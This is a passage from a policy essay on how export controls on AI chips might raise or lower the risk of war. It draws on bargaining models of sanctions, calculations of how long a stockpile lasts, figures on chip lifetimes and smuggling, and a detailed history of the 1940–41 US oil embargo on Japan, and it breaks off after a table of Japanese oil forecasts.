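Hufbauer and colleagues also claim that maximum pressure makes military escalation less likely. Their figures don't test this, because they measure whether sanctions worked, not how often war followed. They made the same claim about Iraq in 1990. The sanctions halved Iraq's economy, but Saddam kept his army in Kuwait until an American-led force drove it out early the next year. Supporters of sanctions could reasonably say that a few months was too short a trial.

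*Sanctions and Preventive War* (McCormack and Pascoe, 2017) models a state that expects to lose ground to a rival and can impose sanctions. Without sanctions, the shift in power might be large enough to make the state attack now. By cutting trade, it can weaken the rival and make the shift gradual enough that it no longer has to fight. According to Peace Science Digest's summary, *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, sanctions in the model reduce consumption in both countries and move military power towards the sender. Moderate sanctions make war much less likely. If sanctions are too weak, the shift in power still happens and the sender still has a reason for war. If they are too severe, the target has reason to arm quickly or to attack before they take hold.

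In the previous section, the coalition was gaining ground on the target. A coalition that pauses frontier AI development will instead lose ground to an outsider that continues, and might be tempted to bomb the outsider's data centres. Chip denial slows the outsider down and makes an attack less attractive to the coalition.

An invented example shows the dangers of denying too little and too much. Suppose either side has reason to fight if its chance would otherwise fall by more than 25 points, the previous section's threshold for very patient states and a war that destroys a fifth of what is at stake. The outsider's chance is 40% today and would reach 80% if it could buy all the chips it wanted, so the coalition has reason to fight now. If denial holds the outsider to 70%, the coalition still loses 30 points and still has reason to fight. If denial would push the outsider down to 10%, the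 outsider has reason to fight. Any final chance between 15% and 65% removes the motive on both sides.

In this example, the depth of denial determines whether there is a risk of war. Pace matters mainly because denial can come too late. If the outsider's chance rose to 70% during a long phase-in before falling back to 50%, the coalition would still have reason to attack early.

McCormack and Pascoe use the case of Iran in the 1980s, when the United States cut off arms and spare parts during Iran's war with Iraq. Iran had bought its forces from the West and had to make do with poor replacements. Of its 500 helicopters, 12 still flew at the end of the war. It received only 184 of the 1,500 tanks it had ordered and less than a quarter of the planned aircraft. Peace Science Digest presents this as pressure strong enough to weaken Iran but too mild to provoke an attack. But eight years of fighting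 must account for some of the losses, and Iran had little to spare for attacking the United States while it was at war with Iraq. The helicopters are a more useful example of equipment that is useless without its supplier, a problem that a target of chip denial would also have with imported chipmaking machines.

McCormack and Pascoe discuss two episodes of this kind. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, cite them among the scholars who explain Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as a choice of war over decline. McCormack and Pascoe also argue that sanctions should be judged against what would have happened without them. Sanctions may have worked even if the target grew stronger, because it might otherwise have grown stronger still.

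Recent history supports the warning about weak sanctions more than the warning about severe ones. In four of the campaigns that Kilcrease studied, against Iraq, Libya, Iran and Venezuela, the United States turned to force after it judged that economic pressure had fallen short. A coalition should therefore worry that its own impatience, as well as the target's, could lead to force.

Iran after 2018 is the obvious modern case of the danger of severe sanctions. *How Sanctions Work* concludes that maximum pressure made Iran more aggressive and showed that sanctions could cause war. Its example is Iran's missile attack on a base with American troops in Iraq in January 2020, but Iran was retaliating for the American killing of General Qasem Soleimani, so sanctions were at most a background cause. The events of 2019 fit the argument better. Iran began to exceed the limits on its nuclear programme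 that May, and many suspected it of attacking oil tankers in June. By 2021, estimates of the time it would need to build a bomb had fallen from a year to a few weeks. Iran's leaders reacted to a large, sudden loss of trade by taking more risks and pursuing a crash nuclear programme, but they did not start an all-out war.

### What the target expects to buy

In a 2015 book, the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that a state deciding whether to fight over trade compares fighting with the trade it expects in future, and that current trade may be a poor guide to future trade. As Monteiro and Debs summarise him, trade supports peace only while states don't fear that their partners will cut them off. A country that still imports everything it needs may turn aggressive if it expects to lose its supply next year, while one that imports little may stay calm if it expects to import more.

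An announced schedule of chip denial can therefore do most of its political damage on the day of the announcement. Suppose a target imports chips worth 100 a year, and the coalition announces that sales will fall to 80 this year, then 60, 40 and 20, and then stop. The table shows how much of the trade's original value remains on the day the target learns of its future supply. The calculation assumes chips are equally useful every year and ignores stockpiling.

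| What the target expects | Patient target (δ = 0.96) | Impatient target (δ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, permanent cutoff | 0% | 0% |
| Announced steps to a permanent cutoff | 8% | 33% |
| Sudden cutoff, full supply again after five years | 82% | 33% |
| Announced steps, full supply again after five years | 89% | 66% |

Under a phased cutoff, the patient target immediately loses 92% of the value of the trade, even though it can still buy four-fifths of its usual chips this year. Phasing therefore preserves very little of that value. A believable date for the return of supply restores most of the lost value, even after a sudden cutoff. Pace matters much more to an impatient target, as in Krainin's calculations.

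Monteiro and Debs argue that Copeland's theory doesn't explain where a state's expectations come from. They say it also doesn't explain why poor prospects should lead to war, since a country that depends on a stronger one for its raw materials will probably lose a war against it.

### When peace itself is wasteful

In their own model, a strong state (the hegemon) controls access to resources that a weaker state (the challenger) needs to grow. The hegemon cannot make a binding promise not to exploit this control. The challenger invests less because it knows it may not keep what it builds. The value it never creates is a cost of peace, which the standard models leave out because they assume a fixed stream of benefits.

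A simple example shows how this can lead to war. Suppose an investment of I produces output worth 2√I and each unit of investment costs 1. A state that kept all its output would invest 1, produce 2 and gain 1. In the model, the challenger's share of any peaceful bargain depends on its threat to fight, so it gets only a fraction p of each extra unit of output, where p is its chance of winning. It therefore invests only p². The two sides together gain 2p − p², which is (1−p)² less than the gain of 1 if the challenger kept everything.

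The shortfall is 0.25 when the challenger has an even chance of winning and 0.56 when it has a one-in-four chance. If a war would cost the two sides 0.4 in total and discounting is negligible, the stronger challenger can reach a peaceful deal but the weaker one cannot. Weakness makes war more likely here, the reverse of its effect under Powell's condition, because a weak state is easier to exploit and so gets less out of peace.

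The result depends on Monteiro and Debs's assumption that the winner can invest freely after victory. That assumption fits a captured oil field better than a captured chip factory, which would still need the coalition to service it. Even so, if a government expects to lose its chip supply in three years, its companies have less reason to build data centres and train engineers for them now, and more reason to pay for inferior domestic substitutes. An announced schedule can therefore slow the target's AI industry before any shipments stop.

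The paper applies the model to Japan in 1941 and to Hitler's declaration of war on the United States four days after Pearl Harbor. Standard models cannot easily explain why either country went to war with the United States, because both were much weaker and were gaining on it. The German case illustrates the role of expectations. In October 1937, Roosevelt called for a "quarantine" of aggressor states. He never imposed one on Germany, but from then on Hitler was convinced that Roosevelt was willing to wage economic war, and Hitler was still complaining about the speech when he declared war in 1941.

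It is hard to know how much weight this deserves. Hitler wrote in 1928 that Germany needed a vast territory in the east to compete with the United States, long before anyone threatened its trade. His fear of economic warfare may have come from plans that he knew would provoke it, and a government with no such plans might have taken the same speech more calmly.

In 2018, Monteiro and Debs expected economic relations between the United States and China to remain a force for peace. Nuclear weapons made war very destructive, and trade rules discouraged Washington from restricting China's access to markets. The nuclear deterrent remains, but trade rules became a much weaker restraint on chip restrictions in October 2022.

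### Steps as a sign of restraint

The calculation in the table assumes that the target believes the whole schedule. The target may doubt that the coalition will finish, because a coalition that wanted to do the most harm would have cut everything at once. Suppose the patient target thinks there is an even chance that sales will stay at 80. After the announcement, the trade then keeps 44% of its original value instead of 8%. The target has that trade to protect by behaving well, and each step that the coalition postpones raises its hopes further.

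Iacoviello interprets the same behaviour as weak commitment, which encourages a target to hold out. Both interpretations are plausible, and a coalition cannot choose which one the target adopts. Small steps may reassure a target that fears the coalition, but one that has decided to resist will take them as evidence that it can outlast the coalition, and will use the time to prepare.

The history of the chip controls makes the reassuring reading harder to accept. Iacoviello sees little expectation that the United States will lift its controls on chipmaking technology, whatever China does. Kilcrease notes that Washington has loosened some chip controls, but for commercial reasons and not in return for any change in China's conduct. A target would find it hard to tell from this how to earn relief.

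The model of Monteiro and Debs also points to a condition that steps would have to meet. Between very patient states, a fully productive peace is possible only if one round of interference by the hegemon changes the balance of power by a limited amount:

(fall in the challenger's chance of winning) × (value of one productive year) ≤ the two sides' yearly cost of war

If a productive year is worth 1 and the two sides would lose 0.1 a year to war, a single round passes the test only if it lowers the challenger's chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points. Small steps pass more easily than large ones, but the test applies to the largest step the hegemon could take in one round, so small steps don't help a coalition that can speed up whenever it likes. The paper suggests that international institutions can supply the missing limit by making the strong state lose more if it singles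 out a weaker one.

Expiry dates written into the rules could have some of the same effect. Fishman proposes that every new American sanction should expire after a fixed term unless the government renews it. He also describes the reverse arrangement, in which relief from sanctions expires unless renewed. The United States tried this with Belarus in 2015, giving Belarusian companies six months of relief after President Lukashenko released six political prisoners. It later renewed the relief several times, eventually for 18 months at a time, and Lukashenko knew that it would lapse if his behaviour got worse. A coalition could write chip restrictions that expire unless renewed, though a target would have little reason to trust the dates until the coalition had let at least one restriction lapse.

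## What a stockpile does to the target's calculations

A stockpile lets a state carry on as before for a while after its chip imports stop. This gives it time to adapt or bargain, which is a reason to wait. But a stockpile also sets a date when the shortage will begin, and it makes conflict less damaging for a state that would lose its imports by fighting. Both are reasons to act. Which matters more depends largely on whether the stock lasts until home factories can replace the imports, since the state would then avoid the shortage altogether.

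### How long a stock lasts

The runway is the stock divided by the amount that has to come out of it each month:

runway in months = stock ÷ (monthly use − monthly home output)

Imagine a state that installs 100,000 accelerators a month, of which it makes 20,000 and imports 80,000. If it has stockpiled 960,000 when the coalition ends all sales, its runway is 12 months.

The state is also building factories that will make the missing 80,000 accelerators a month. If they open 10 months after the cutoff, the state never runs short and has 160,000 accelerators left over. If they open after 48 months, the state runs short for 36 months and can install only a fifth of what it planned during that time.

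Now suppose the coalition announces the cutoff a year ahead and the state doubles its imports to 160,000 a month for that year. It then has 1,920,000 accelerators in store when sales end, enough for 24 months. The shortage starts 36 months after the announcement instead of 12. Half of that delay comes from the extra year of normal supply and half from the extra buying.

| Coalition's action | Stock runs out (months after announcement) | Home factories replace imports | Length of shortage |
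|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate cutoff | 12 | month 10 | none |
| Immediate cutoff | 12 | month 48 | 36 months |
| A year's notice, imports up by a quarter | 27 | month 48 | 21 months |
| A year's notice, imports doubled | 36 | month 48 | 12 months |

If the target gets N months' notice and can raise its imports by a fraction x during that time, the shortage comes N(1 + x) months after notice is given.

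The example assumes that home output jumps on one day and that planned use never grows. If home output rose evenly instead, the original stock could cover a gap that took 24 months to close. Growing demand would use up the stock sooner. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. If the state expanded its installations at that rate to keep up, the 960,000 accelerators would last only about seven and a half months.

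China's own chip factories look more likely to be ready late than early. Epoch AI thinks that if Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Firms do much of the front-loading, and they can start before an official announcement. American officials had signalled controls on HBM for nine months before the rule of December 2024, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). Huawei and Baidu reportedly stockpiled 6 million stacks from Samsung in that time, and Chinese firms bought another 7 million in the last month before the rule took effect. It makes sense for buying to peak late, because early buyers tie up money in goods that lose value and may be preparing for a control that never comes. Publishing the rule removes that doubt, so even a grace period of a few weeks can add a lot to a stockpile, at least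 for parts that sellers have to spare.

### The time a stock buys and the date it sets

A patient government gains little from delay alone, as in the war models. At an annual discount factor of 0.96, a loss three years from now counts about 12% less than the same loss today. The delay helps more if the target uses it to finish its factories, rewrite its software for weaker chips or reach a deal.

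A large stockpile helps the target in negotiations, but the advantage shrinks each month as the stockpile runs down. Two months into a 12-month stockpile, the target can refuse a bad offer and manage for ten more months. By month 11, it can barely refuse anything. The coalition therefore has a reason to stall, and a target that expects stalling has a reason to push for a settlement while its stockpile is still large. It could do that by offering inspections early or by threatening something drastic.

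The target's last good moment to act comes well before its stockpile runs out. If the stockpile will last 12 months and the target expects a six-month war, it has to start by month six to stay fully supplied throughout. A target whose chip factories will open in month 10 has no such deadline, because it can wait for them.

The deadline can also appear late. Chip factories are hard to build, and officials who promised them for month ten may admit in month nine that they need three more years. The government would then go from having no deadline to having one three months away. The coalition might have taken the government's earlier calm as a sign that the controls were tolerable.

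### What a target can store

Finished accelerators are the simplest thing to store, since they need only a data centre and electricity.

Parts are useful only in matching sets. Suppose an accelerator needs two dies and eight stacks of HBM, and the target holds 1.6 million dies and 8 million stacks. The dies are enough for 800,000 accelerators, with 1.6 million stacks left over. By the runway formula, that covers the gap of 80,000 accelerators a month for ten months. But if the target's packaging plants can assemble only 40,000 a month, it runs short from the first day and takes 20 months to use up the dies. The formula therefore overstates how well a stock of parts covers the gap when the plants can't assemble them fast enough.

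Stockpiled parts also work only in particular designs. Epoch AI explains that much of the HBM Huawei stockpiled from Samsung is HBM2E, an older type that doesn't fit Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT accelerator. Huawei would probably put it into the older Ascend 910C, many of whose dies reportedly came from TSMC. Without those dies, much of the memory would have been useless.

In the formula, machines raise monthly home output instead of adding to the stock. Money spent on a lithography machine during a notice period can therefore help the target more than the same money spent on accelerators, provided the supplier keeps servicing the machine. AI Frontiers urges the United States to press the Netherlands to end the servicing of all ASML machines in China, so that the machines already there become less useful over time. Stored accelerators are less vulnerable to a cutoff in support, though they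 too sometimes need the maker's help.

### Failures, ageing and rivals that keep growing

A common claim is that GPUs, the kind of accelerator Nvidia sells, last three years at most under heavy use. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces it to an anonymous Google engineer quoted by an anonymous investor. Better evidence points to longer lives. On the American supercomputer Titan, over 95% of the GPUs in the best-cooled part survived three years, and over 90% of those in the coolest positions survived six. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that the company had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip that first went on sale in 2020. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the operators of the French supercomputer Jean Zay run GPUs hard for five to six years, then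 keep them for several more in lighter use.

The newest chips run hotter and may fail more often. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* cites a Meta study that found a 9% annual failure rate. At that rate, a stockpile loses about a quarter of its accelerators in three years and half in a little over seven.

A state cut off from the makers might lose equipment faster, because it couldn't send broken machines back for repair. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failures of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, and that many of these failures needed repair by the vendor. If a target could make no repairs, it would lose between a fifth and nearly half of its equipment in a year. That is a worst case, since engineers can reuse working parts from broken machines and many faults don't need new parts. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues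 (2025) studied 1,168 GPUs over two and a half years and found that resets and reboots cleared many of the errors. They still estimate that a large system needs 5–20% spare capacity to keep running.

Memory may be a particular weakness. Cui and colleagues found it far more reliable than the rest of the GPU, but *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had become the leading problem in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Even with plenty of spare HBM stacks, a target would have difficulty replacing a failed one inside a finished chip.

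Accelerators usually become unprofitable before they break. Fortune (2026) cites an analysis in which an Nvidia H100 earns $36,000 in its second year and loses more than $4,400 in its fourth, because newer chips do far more work for the same electricity. Epoch AI puts the median time from a chip's release to its last use in training one of the world's largest models at 3.9 years, though that figure rests on only five recent designs.

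These figures describe buyers who can get newer chips. A company with limited electricity replaces its H100s because Nvidia will sell it better ones. A state cut off from new chips cannot do this, so its old accelerators may be worth more to it after the cutoff than before.

If the world's computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a target with a fixed stock of chips would keep only about 3% of its original share after three years. Chip failures at Meta's rate would cut that to 2%. The target's position relative to its rivals therefore depends much less on chip failures than on the coalition's expansion.

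### Chips keep working and fuel does not

An accelerator keeps computing for years after it leaves the warehouse, whereas oil is gone once a state uses it. When an oil stockpile runs out, consumption has to fall immediately to what the state can still produce. A country that used oil in the same proportions as in the example would lose four-fifths of its supply in one day.

The accelerator importer's computing power stops growing instead. Suppose it had 2 million accelerators in use at the cutoff and 9% fail each year. When its stockpile runs out 12 months later, it has nearly 3 million. After that, its factories add 240,000 a year while about 270,000 fail, so the total falls by only about 1% a year. Its banks and laboratories do not suddenly lose computing power when the stockpile runs out.

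This makes the deadline softer for chips than for oil, but it also means that the target's relative decline starts earlier. The target's computing power grew by about half during the year it was using up its stock. If the rest of the world's more than tripled in that time, the target's share fell by more than half, even though it installed every accelerator it had planned to.

A government gambling on a crash AI programme would therefore do better at the start of the runway than at the end. If its data centres could take the stored accelerators, it could install them all at once instead of spreading them over 12 months. Unlike an oil importer, which has little reason to burn its reserve early, a chip importer is most tempted to act just after it finishes front-loading, and its advantage shrinks with every month the chips stay in the warehouse.

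### A cheaper conflict

A state that depends on imported accelerators stands to lose its supply if it fights its suppliers. A stockpile reduces that loss and therefore the state's cost of war, the term d in the bargaining models.

Krainin's example allows a rough estimate of the effect. In it, war destroys a fifth of everything at stake, and the threshold for fighting is a one-step shift of about 27 percentage points. Suppose part of that destruction is the loss of imported chips for three years, and those chips provide a quarter of each year's benefits. With a discount factor of 0.96, the lost chips account for about 3% of the whole stream of benefits. A stockpile covering all three years would cut the destruction from 20% to 17% and the threshold from 27 points to 23. A one-year stockpile would lower the threshold only to about 26.

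This effect is modest because a war does so much other damage. It would be larger for a short blockade or a limited seizure of territory, where lost trade might be most of the damage.

The stockpile's effect also depends on imports still arriving. A target that has already lost all its supply loses no more chips by fighting, whether it has a large stock or none. A sudden, total cutoff therefore also reduces what the target would lose by fighting, since it removes trade that the target might have behaved well to keep. Under announced steps, the target still has some imports to protect, but they shrink while its stockpile grows, so it has the fewest chips to lose when the stock is full and the last shipment is about to arrive.

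### What the coalition can see

The coalition knows roughly what its companies sold, but not how much the target smuggled or has already used. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100) into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's computing power. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI estimates that investigators and journalists have found between 10% and 80% of it.

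Smuggling that continues after the cutoff lengthens the runway more than its size suggests. Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggling in 2025 is about 40,000 H100-equivalents a month. If the state in the example smuggled in that many accelerators, it would need only 40,000 a month from its stock, and its runway would double to 24 months. A coalition that didn't know about the smuggling would expect a shortage after one year. When none appeared, it might decide that denial had failed and turn to harsher measures, as Washington did with Iraq.

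Overestimating the stockpile is probably more dangerous than underestimating it. A coalition that thinks the target has two years of chips will negotiate slowly. If the target really has four months' worth, it may think the coalition is deliberately stalling until the chips run out. The target could correct the mistake by letting the coalition inspect its warehouses, but that would reveal how soon it will have to give in.

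Boxed chips are also harder to find than working ones because a data centre, unlike a warehouse, draws power and gives off heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that about a million of the 20.2 million chips produced cannot be traced to an owner. It describes a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents as difficult to conceal but doesn't rule out a hidden one.

Better tracking would help governments monitor future sales. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine methods that governments could introduce in about a year to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. Those checks would do little about memory that a buyer stockpiled in 2024. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that governments start tracking existing chips now, before any agreement requires the information.

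### Storage, substitution and seizure

Oil importers have faced the same choices for a century. In *Black Gold and Blackmail*, the political scientist Rosemary Kelanic (2020) argues that how a great power prepares for an oil cutoff depends on the gap between the oil it produces and the oil it needs for its strategic aims, and on how easily an enemy could interrupt its imports by force.

Her strategies range from modest to extreme, as Lala Muradova summarises them in a review of the book. A state can make itself more self-sufficient, for example by storing oil. It can also seek indirect control of oil by allying with countries that have it, or direct control by annexing them. States with small oil shortfalls and safe imports can stop at storage and conservation, as Germany did in the early Nazi period.

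By these measures, a state without an advanced chip industry is very vulnerable. Its gap is large, and its suppliers can cut it off more easily than oil sellers can cut off a buyer. Kelanic finds that oil sanctions are very difficult to enforce because oil trades on a global market, so in practice only a blockade threatens a great power's supply. So few firms make chips and their parts that a coalition can stop most of the trade with export licences instead of a blockade, although smugglers will carry some of it.

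The target can still stockpile, but mostly before the cutoff. It can also use substitutes, though they may perform worse and suit only some tasks. According to Epoch AI, Huawei apparently designed its Ascend 950PR around a slower kind of memory that a Chinese firm can supply in quantity, giving up half the memory bandwidth of its predecessor. It aimed the chip at the part of running a model that depends least on memory speed.

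The target can still exert indirect control through trade. It can't easily turn Japan or the Netherlands into an ally, but it can make their companies depend on sales to it. While the United States was writing its December 2024 rules, Japanese lobbying helped keep the Chinese memory maker CXMT off the stricter of two blacklists, according to AI Frontiers. The Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron got 45% of its revenue from China. A target that wants to slow a coalition down may therefore gain more from pressure by suppliers' shareholders than from its own military.

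Seizing chip factories would work much less well than seizing oil fields, because a captured factory would still depend on the coalition for servicing. Even for oil, the case for conquest is weak. In *Article Review 64*, Goldberg (2016) discusses Emily Meierding's argument that nobody has fought a true war for oil, because invading a country and then producing and selling its oil costs too much. She excludes Japan's capture of the Dutch East Indies because Japan's leaders were trying to save the state, not to make money. Goldberg thinks she is probably right about the costs but objects to this exclusion. He writes that governments may fight over oil or anything else when they believe the state's existence is in danger, and he asks why Japan's leaders believed that in 1940 and apparently did not during the 1973 oil crisis.

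## Japan and American oil, 1940–1941

Japan still had more than a year's supply of oil in storage when it attacked the United States, nineteen weeks after Washington froze its assets. No other supply cut that began in steps and ended in a sudden cutoff has left such full records. *Review of the diplomatic conversations*, from the congressional inquiry into the Pearl Harbor attack, draws on hundreds of captured Japanese documents and on the memoirs of Prince Konoye, Japan's prime minister until October 1941. The records show that Japanese leaders used their oil stock to work out how long they could wait before going to war. They also show that Japan could have regained its oil supply by giving up its conquests in China and Indochina, which its army refused to do, so the cutoff explains the war's timing better than its cause.

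### A year of partial limits

Japan imported 80% of its oil from the United States, according to Financial History (2020). It had been fighting in China since July 1937, and the United States wanted Japan's troops out. In July 1939 the United States gave six months' notice that it would end the two countries' commercial treaty, which was an obstacle to restricting trade. *The Pacific War*, a chapter of the Tokyo war crimes tribunal's judgment, gives dates for most of the steps that followed, and Defense Media Network describes the Export Control Act of July 1940 and the first limits under it.

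| Date | American step | What Japan could still buy |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January 1940 | The commercial treaty ends | Everything |
| July 1940 | Congress lets the president restrict exports needed for defence; Roosevelt limits the best aviation gasoline and some steel and scrap | Crude oil, most gasoline, much scrap |
| Autumn 1940 | The limits extend to all iron and steel scrap | Crude oil, most gasoline |
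| February–May 1941 | Copper, brass, zinc, nickel, potash and scrap rubber join the list | Crude oil, most gasoline |
| 26 July 1941 | Roosevelt freezes Japanese assets | Only what officials license |
| 1 August 1941 | Roosevelt bans motor and aviation fuel and caps other oil products | Some low-grade oil on paper, none in practice |

The tribunal also dates a ban on nearly all petroleum exports to 20 June 1941. That can't be right for Japan, because five weeks later Roosevelt told the Japanese ambassador, Admiral Nomura, that he was still letting oil through. In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Welles)*, Welles (1941) recorded the president's explanation that cutting off the oil would have given Japan an incentive or a pretext to seize the Netherlands East Indies, the oil-rich Dutch colony that is now Indonesia.

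*Memorandum by Miss Ruth Bacon of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs*, written after the freeze, lists other reasons the State Department had for delaying an oil embargo. Other oil-producing countries would not join one unless the United States promised them military help. American commanders said they could not yet fight in the Atlantic and the Pacific at once. The Dutch were negotiating with Japan over oil, and Washington did not want to weaken their position. Phased denial gave Japan time, but Bacon counted the delay as a success because it also gave the United States and its friends two years to strengthen the Philippines, Singapore and the Indies while the war in China wore Japan down.

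### What Japan bought in the meantime

The limit on aviation gasoline did very little. Yost, in *The Export of Petroleum Products to Japan*, reported to the State Department in the spring of 1941 that it covered only the very high grades that American forces used. Since July 1940 the Department had licensed 9.2 million barrels of other gasoline for Japan, more than twice Japan's normal annual imports from all sources before the war. Most of it was good enough for aircraft, or would be after simple processing. Many applicants stated frankly that the Japanese army or navy would use it for flying.

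Yost calculated that Japan could import at least three times as much gasoline as normal in 1941 if the rules did not change. The Department had also licensed about 22 million barrels of crude oil, more than Japan had imported from the United States in any year of its war in China. Japanese buyers were concentrating on the crudes that yielded the most aviation fuel.

But when Yost wrote, about 5 million barrels of the licensed gasoline and three-quarters of the licensed crude had not yet left the United States. The freeze came only a few months later, so some of the oil that Japan had permission to buy probably never arrived.

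Yost proposed widening the definition of aviation fuel and capping other gasoline at pre-war quantities. He also recommended delaying most of this until Japan's foreign minister had returned from a trip to Europe and the Dutch had renewed their oil contract with Japan. The delay made diplomatic sense, but it would allow more shipments.

Warshipsresearch's *Japanese naval oil storage on 27 June 1941* (2024) gives estimates of Japan's oil stocks by the American naval attaché in Tokyo. He estimated that the navy held at least 3.3 million tons. Estimates of the national total ranged from 6 million tons (Dutch) to 10.8 million (British), and he thought the British figure was more accurate. The Dutch source put yearly use at about 5 million tons of crude oil and 940,000 tons of gasoline. At that rate, without imports and ignoring Japan's small home output, the stock would have lasted 12 to 22 months.

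Japan's Planning Board, which coordinated the war economy, counted 8.4 million tons of oil in the home islands in late October. Subtracting four months' use from the British estimate gives 8.8 million tons, so the attaché could have calculated how long Japan's oil would last about as well as Tokyo did.

### The argument in Washington

Army intelligence wanted severe sanctions at once. Miles (1941), in *Sanctions against Japan*, argued on 25 July that mild restraints had failed, since Japan was moving into southern Indochina despite them. He thought the United States could wreck Japan's economy completely without provoking a declaration of war or any aggression that Japan wasn't already planning, and that Britain and the United States could make better use of the supplies. The public also favored tougher measures. The eastern United States was short of fuel that summer, and Roosevelt told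 Nomura that Americans could not understand why they should save gasoline while their government let Japan have oil.

*Planning for War With Germany or Japan or Both* describes a December 1940 study by Colonel McNarney of the Army Air Corps and Captain Turner, who directed war plans for the chief of naval operations, Admiral Harold Stark. They warned that Japan might suddenly attack American forces if American measures seriously threatened its economy or military ventures. They advised against any step that would provoke an attack while the United States rearmed.

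Morton's *Japan's Decision for War* reports that Stark advised Roosevelt not to impose the freeze. When the president went ahead, Stark told the commander of the Asiatic Fleet to take precautions. *The Fatal Turn*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, reports that military planners objected that the freeze might force Japan to fight for oil and so endanger American interests in the Atlantic. Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, thought the cycle of reprisals would end in "eventual war".

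Miles was right that Japan already meant to expand south, but he was badly wrong about its willingness to fight the United States. Turner and McNarney foresaw a surprise attack a year before it came.

Roosevelt thought Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941 had reduced the immediate danger in the Atlantic, which let him take a stronger line in the Pacific. Bacon's memorandum argued that Japan now risked attack from all sides and so was less likely, for the time being, to respond to an oil embargo by moving promptly against the Indies.

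But the United States had stopped the oil about seven months before its defences in the Philippines were due to be complete, in March 1942. In August it began sending heavy bombers there, hoping to deter Japan. In November about a million tons of equipment for the islands was still waiting in American ports. Army planners expected Japan to hold off until the spring.

### A freeze that became an embargo

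Washington's written policy was to limit Japan's oil, not to end it. *The Under Secretary of State (Welles) to President Roosevelt* recommended limiting the oil's quality and capping its quantity at the 1935–36 level. Roosevelt wrote "SW OK. FDR" on the letter. United Press Association's *Embargo on Oil* reported that the order of 1 August banned motor fuel, oils suitable for aircraft and the raw stocks for making them, and limited other petroleum products to their usual pre-war quantities.

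But Japan now needed one permission to export the oil and another to pay for it with its frozen dollars. Under Welles's letter, the committee that controlled the money held all oil applications until the new export rules were in place. The payments never resumed. The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy* attributes this to Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, whose handling of the freeze turned it into a full embargo while Roosevelt was away. Roosevelt let the embargo stand when he returned, apparently because he feared being called an appeaser. Britain and the Dutch authorities in the Indies also froze Japanese assets, so Japan could not simply buy elsewhere.

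Even Japanese accounts give no single date for the cutoff. *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, a history written from the Japanese navy's standpoint, lists an embargo on aviation gasoline on 1 August, a general embargo on 17 August and a further gasoline embargo on 8 October. The confusion may have arisen because nobody in Washington announced that Japan would get no more oil.

The freeze surprised Tokyo. Japan had moved into southern Indochina partly to frighten the Dutch into selling it oil, after talks with them broke down in June. According to the same history, the government and the high command had put the chance of a break in trade with the United States at 50 percent or less. After a year of mild American measures, they probably expected another one. If so, phasing in the restrictions made the freeze more of a shock, because it had led Japan to underestimate how far Washington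 would go.

### The stock as a clock

On 29 July Teiichi Suzuki, president of the Planning Board, reported to the government and the high command on Japan's resources for war. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, another Japanese study of the period, quotes his conclusion that Japan would soon run out of resources, would be unable to defend itself, and had to decide "without hesitation". Morton writes that Suzuki expected the blockade to cause Japan's collapse within two years.

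Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the naval general staff, told the emperor that the fleet had enough oil for about eighteen months of war. He doubted that Japan could win a sweeping victory in that time, and he advised dropping the alliance with Germany and Italy and reaching an agreement with the United States. At first, then, the navy saw the limited oil supply as a reason to settle. The army thought that Japan had enough oil to fight and that leaving the alliance might gain Japan nothing.

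By mid-August the army and navy had agreed to attack the Philippines and Malaya at the same time and then advance quickly to the oil fields of the Indies. On 6 September an Imperial Conference, a formal meeting of ministers and commanders before the emperor, resolved to prepare for war while negotiating, and to choose war if the talks offered little hope by early October. Konoye apparently did not read this as a decision for war, but his war minister, General Hideki Tojo, did.

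On 24 September the army and navy chiefs demanded a decision by 15 October at the latest, partly because Japan's supplies, including oil, were running down. They also argued that each day of delay hurt Japan because the United States was rearming, that the weather limited when they could attack, and that they needed to finish most of the southern campaign by mid-March in case the Soviet Union attacked in the north. Even with unlimited oil, Japan would have faced time pressure because the American fleet was growing.

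Nagano had changed his position by 7 October, when he refused to extend the deadline for hopeless negotiations. On 12 October Konoye called his senior ministers to his home. Konoye and his foreign minister suggested that concessions over the troops in China might still produce an agreement, and Tojo opposed them, according to a summary of the minutes by JACAR, Japan's online archive of official records. Konoye resigned four days later. Tojo succeeded him, and the emperor instructed him to reconsider the whole policy without regard to the September decision.

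So the deadline passed without a Japanese attack. The new government reviewed everything, and on 30 October Suzuki presented figures for a war beginning in early December. Japan would have to capture the southern oil fields within four or five months. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy* gives the forecasts below. The last column is calculated from the others and excludes Japan's own small output.

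| Million tons | Oil from captured fields | Stock at end of year | Implied use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | – | 8.40 | – |
| First year | 0.85 | 2.55 | 6.70 |
| Second year | 2.60 | 0.15 | 5.00 |
| Third year | 5.30 | 0.70 | 4.75 |

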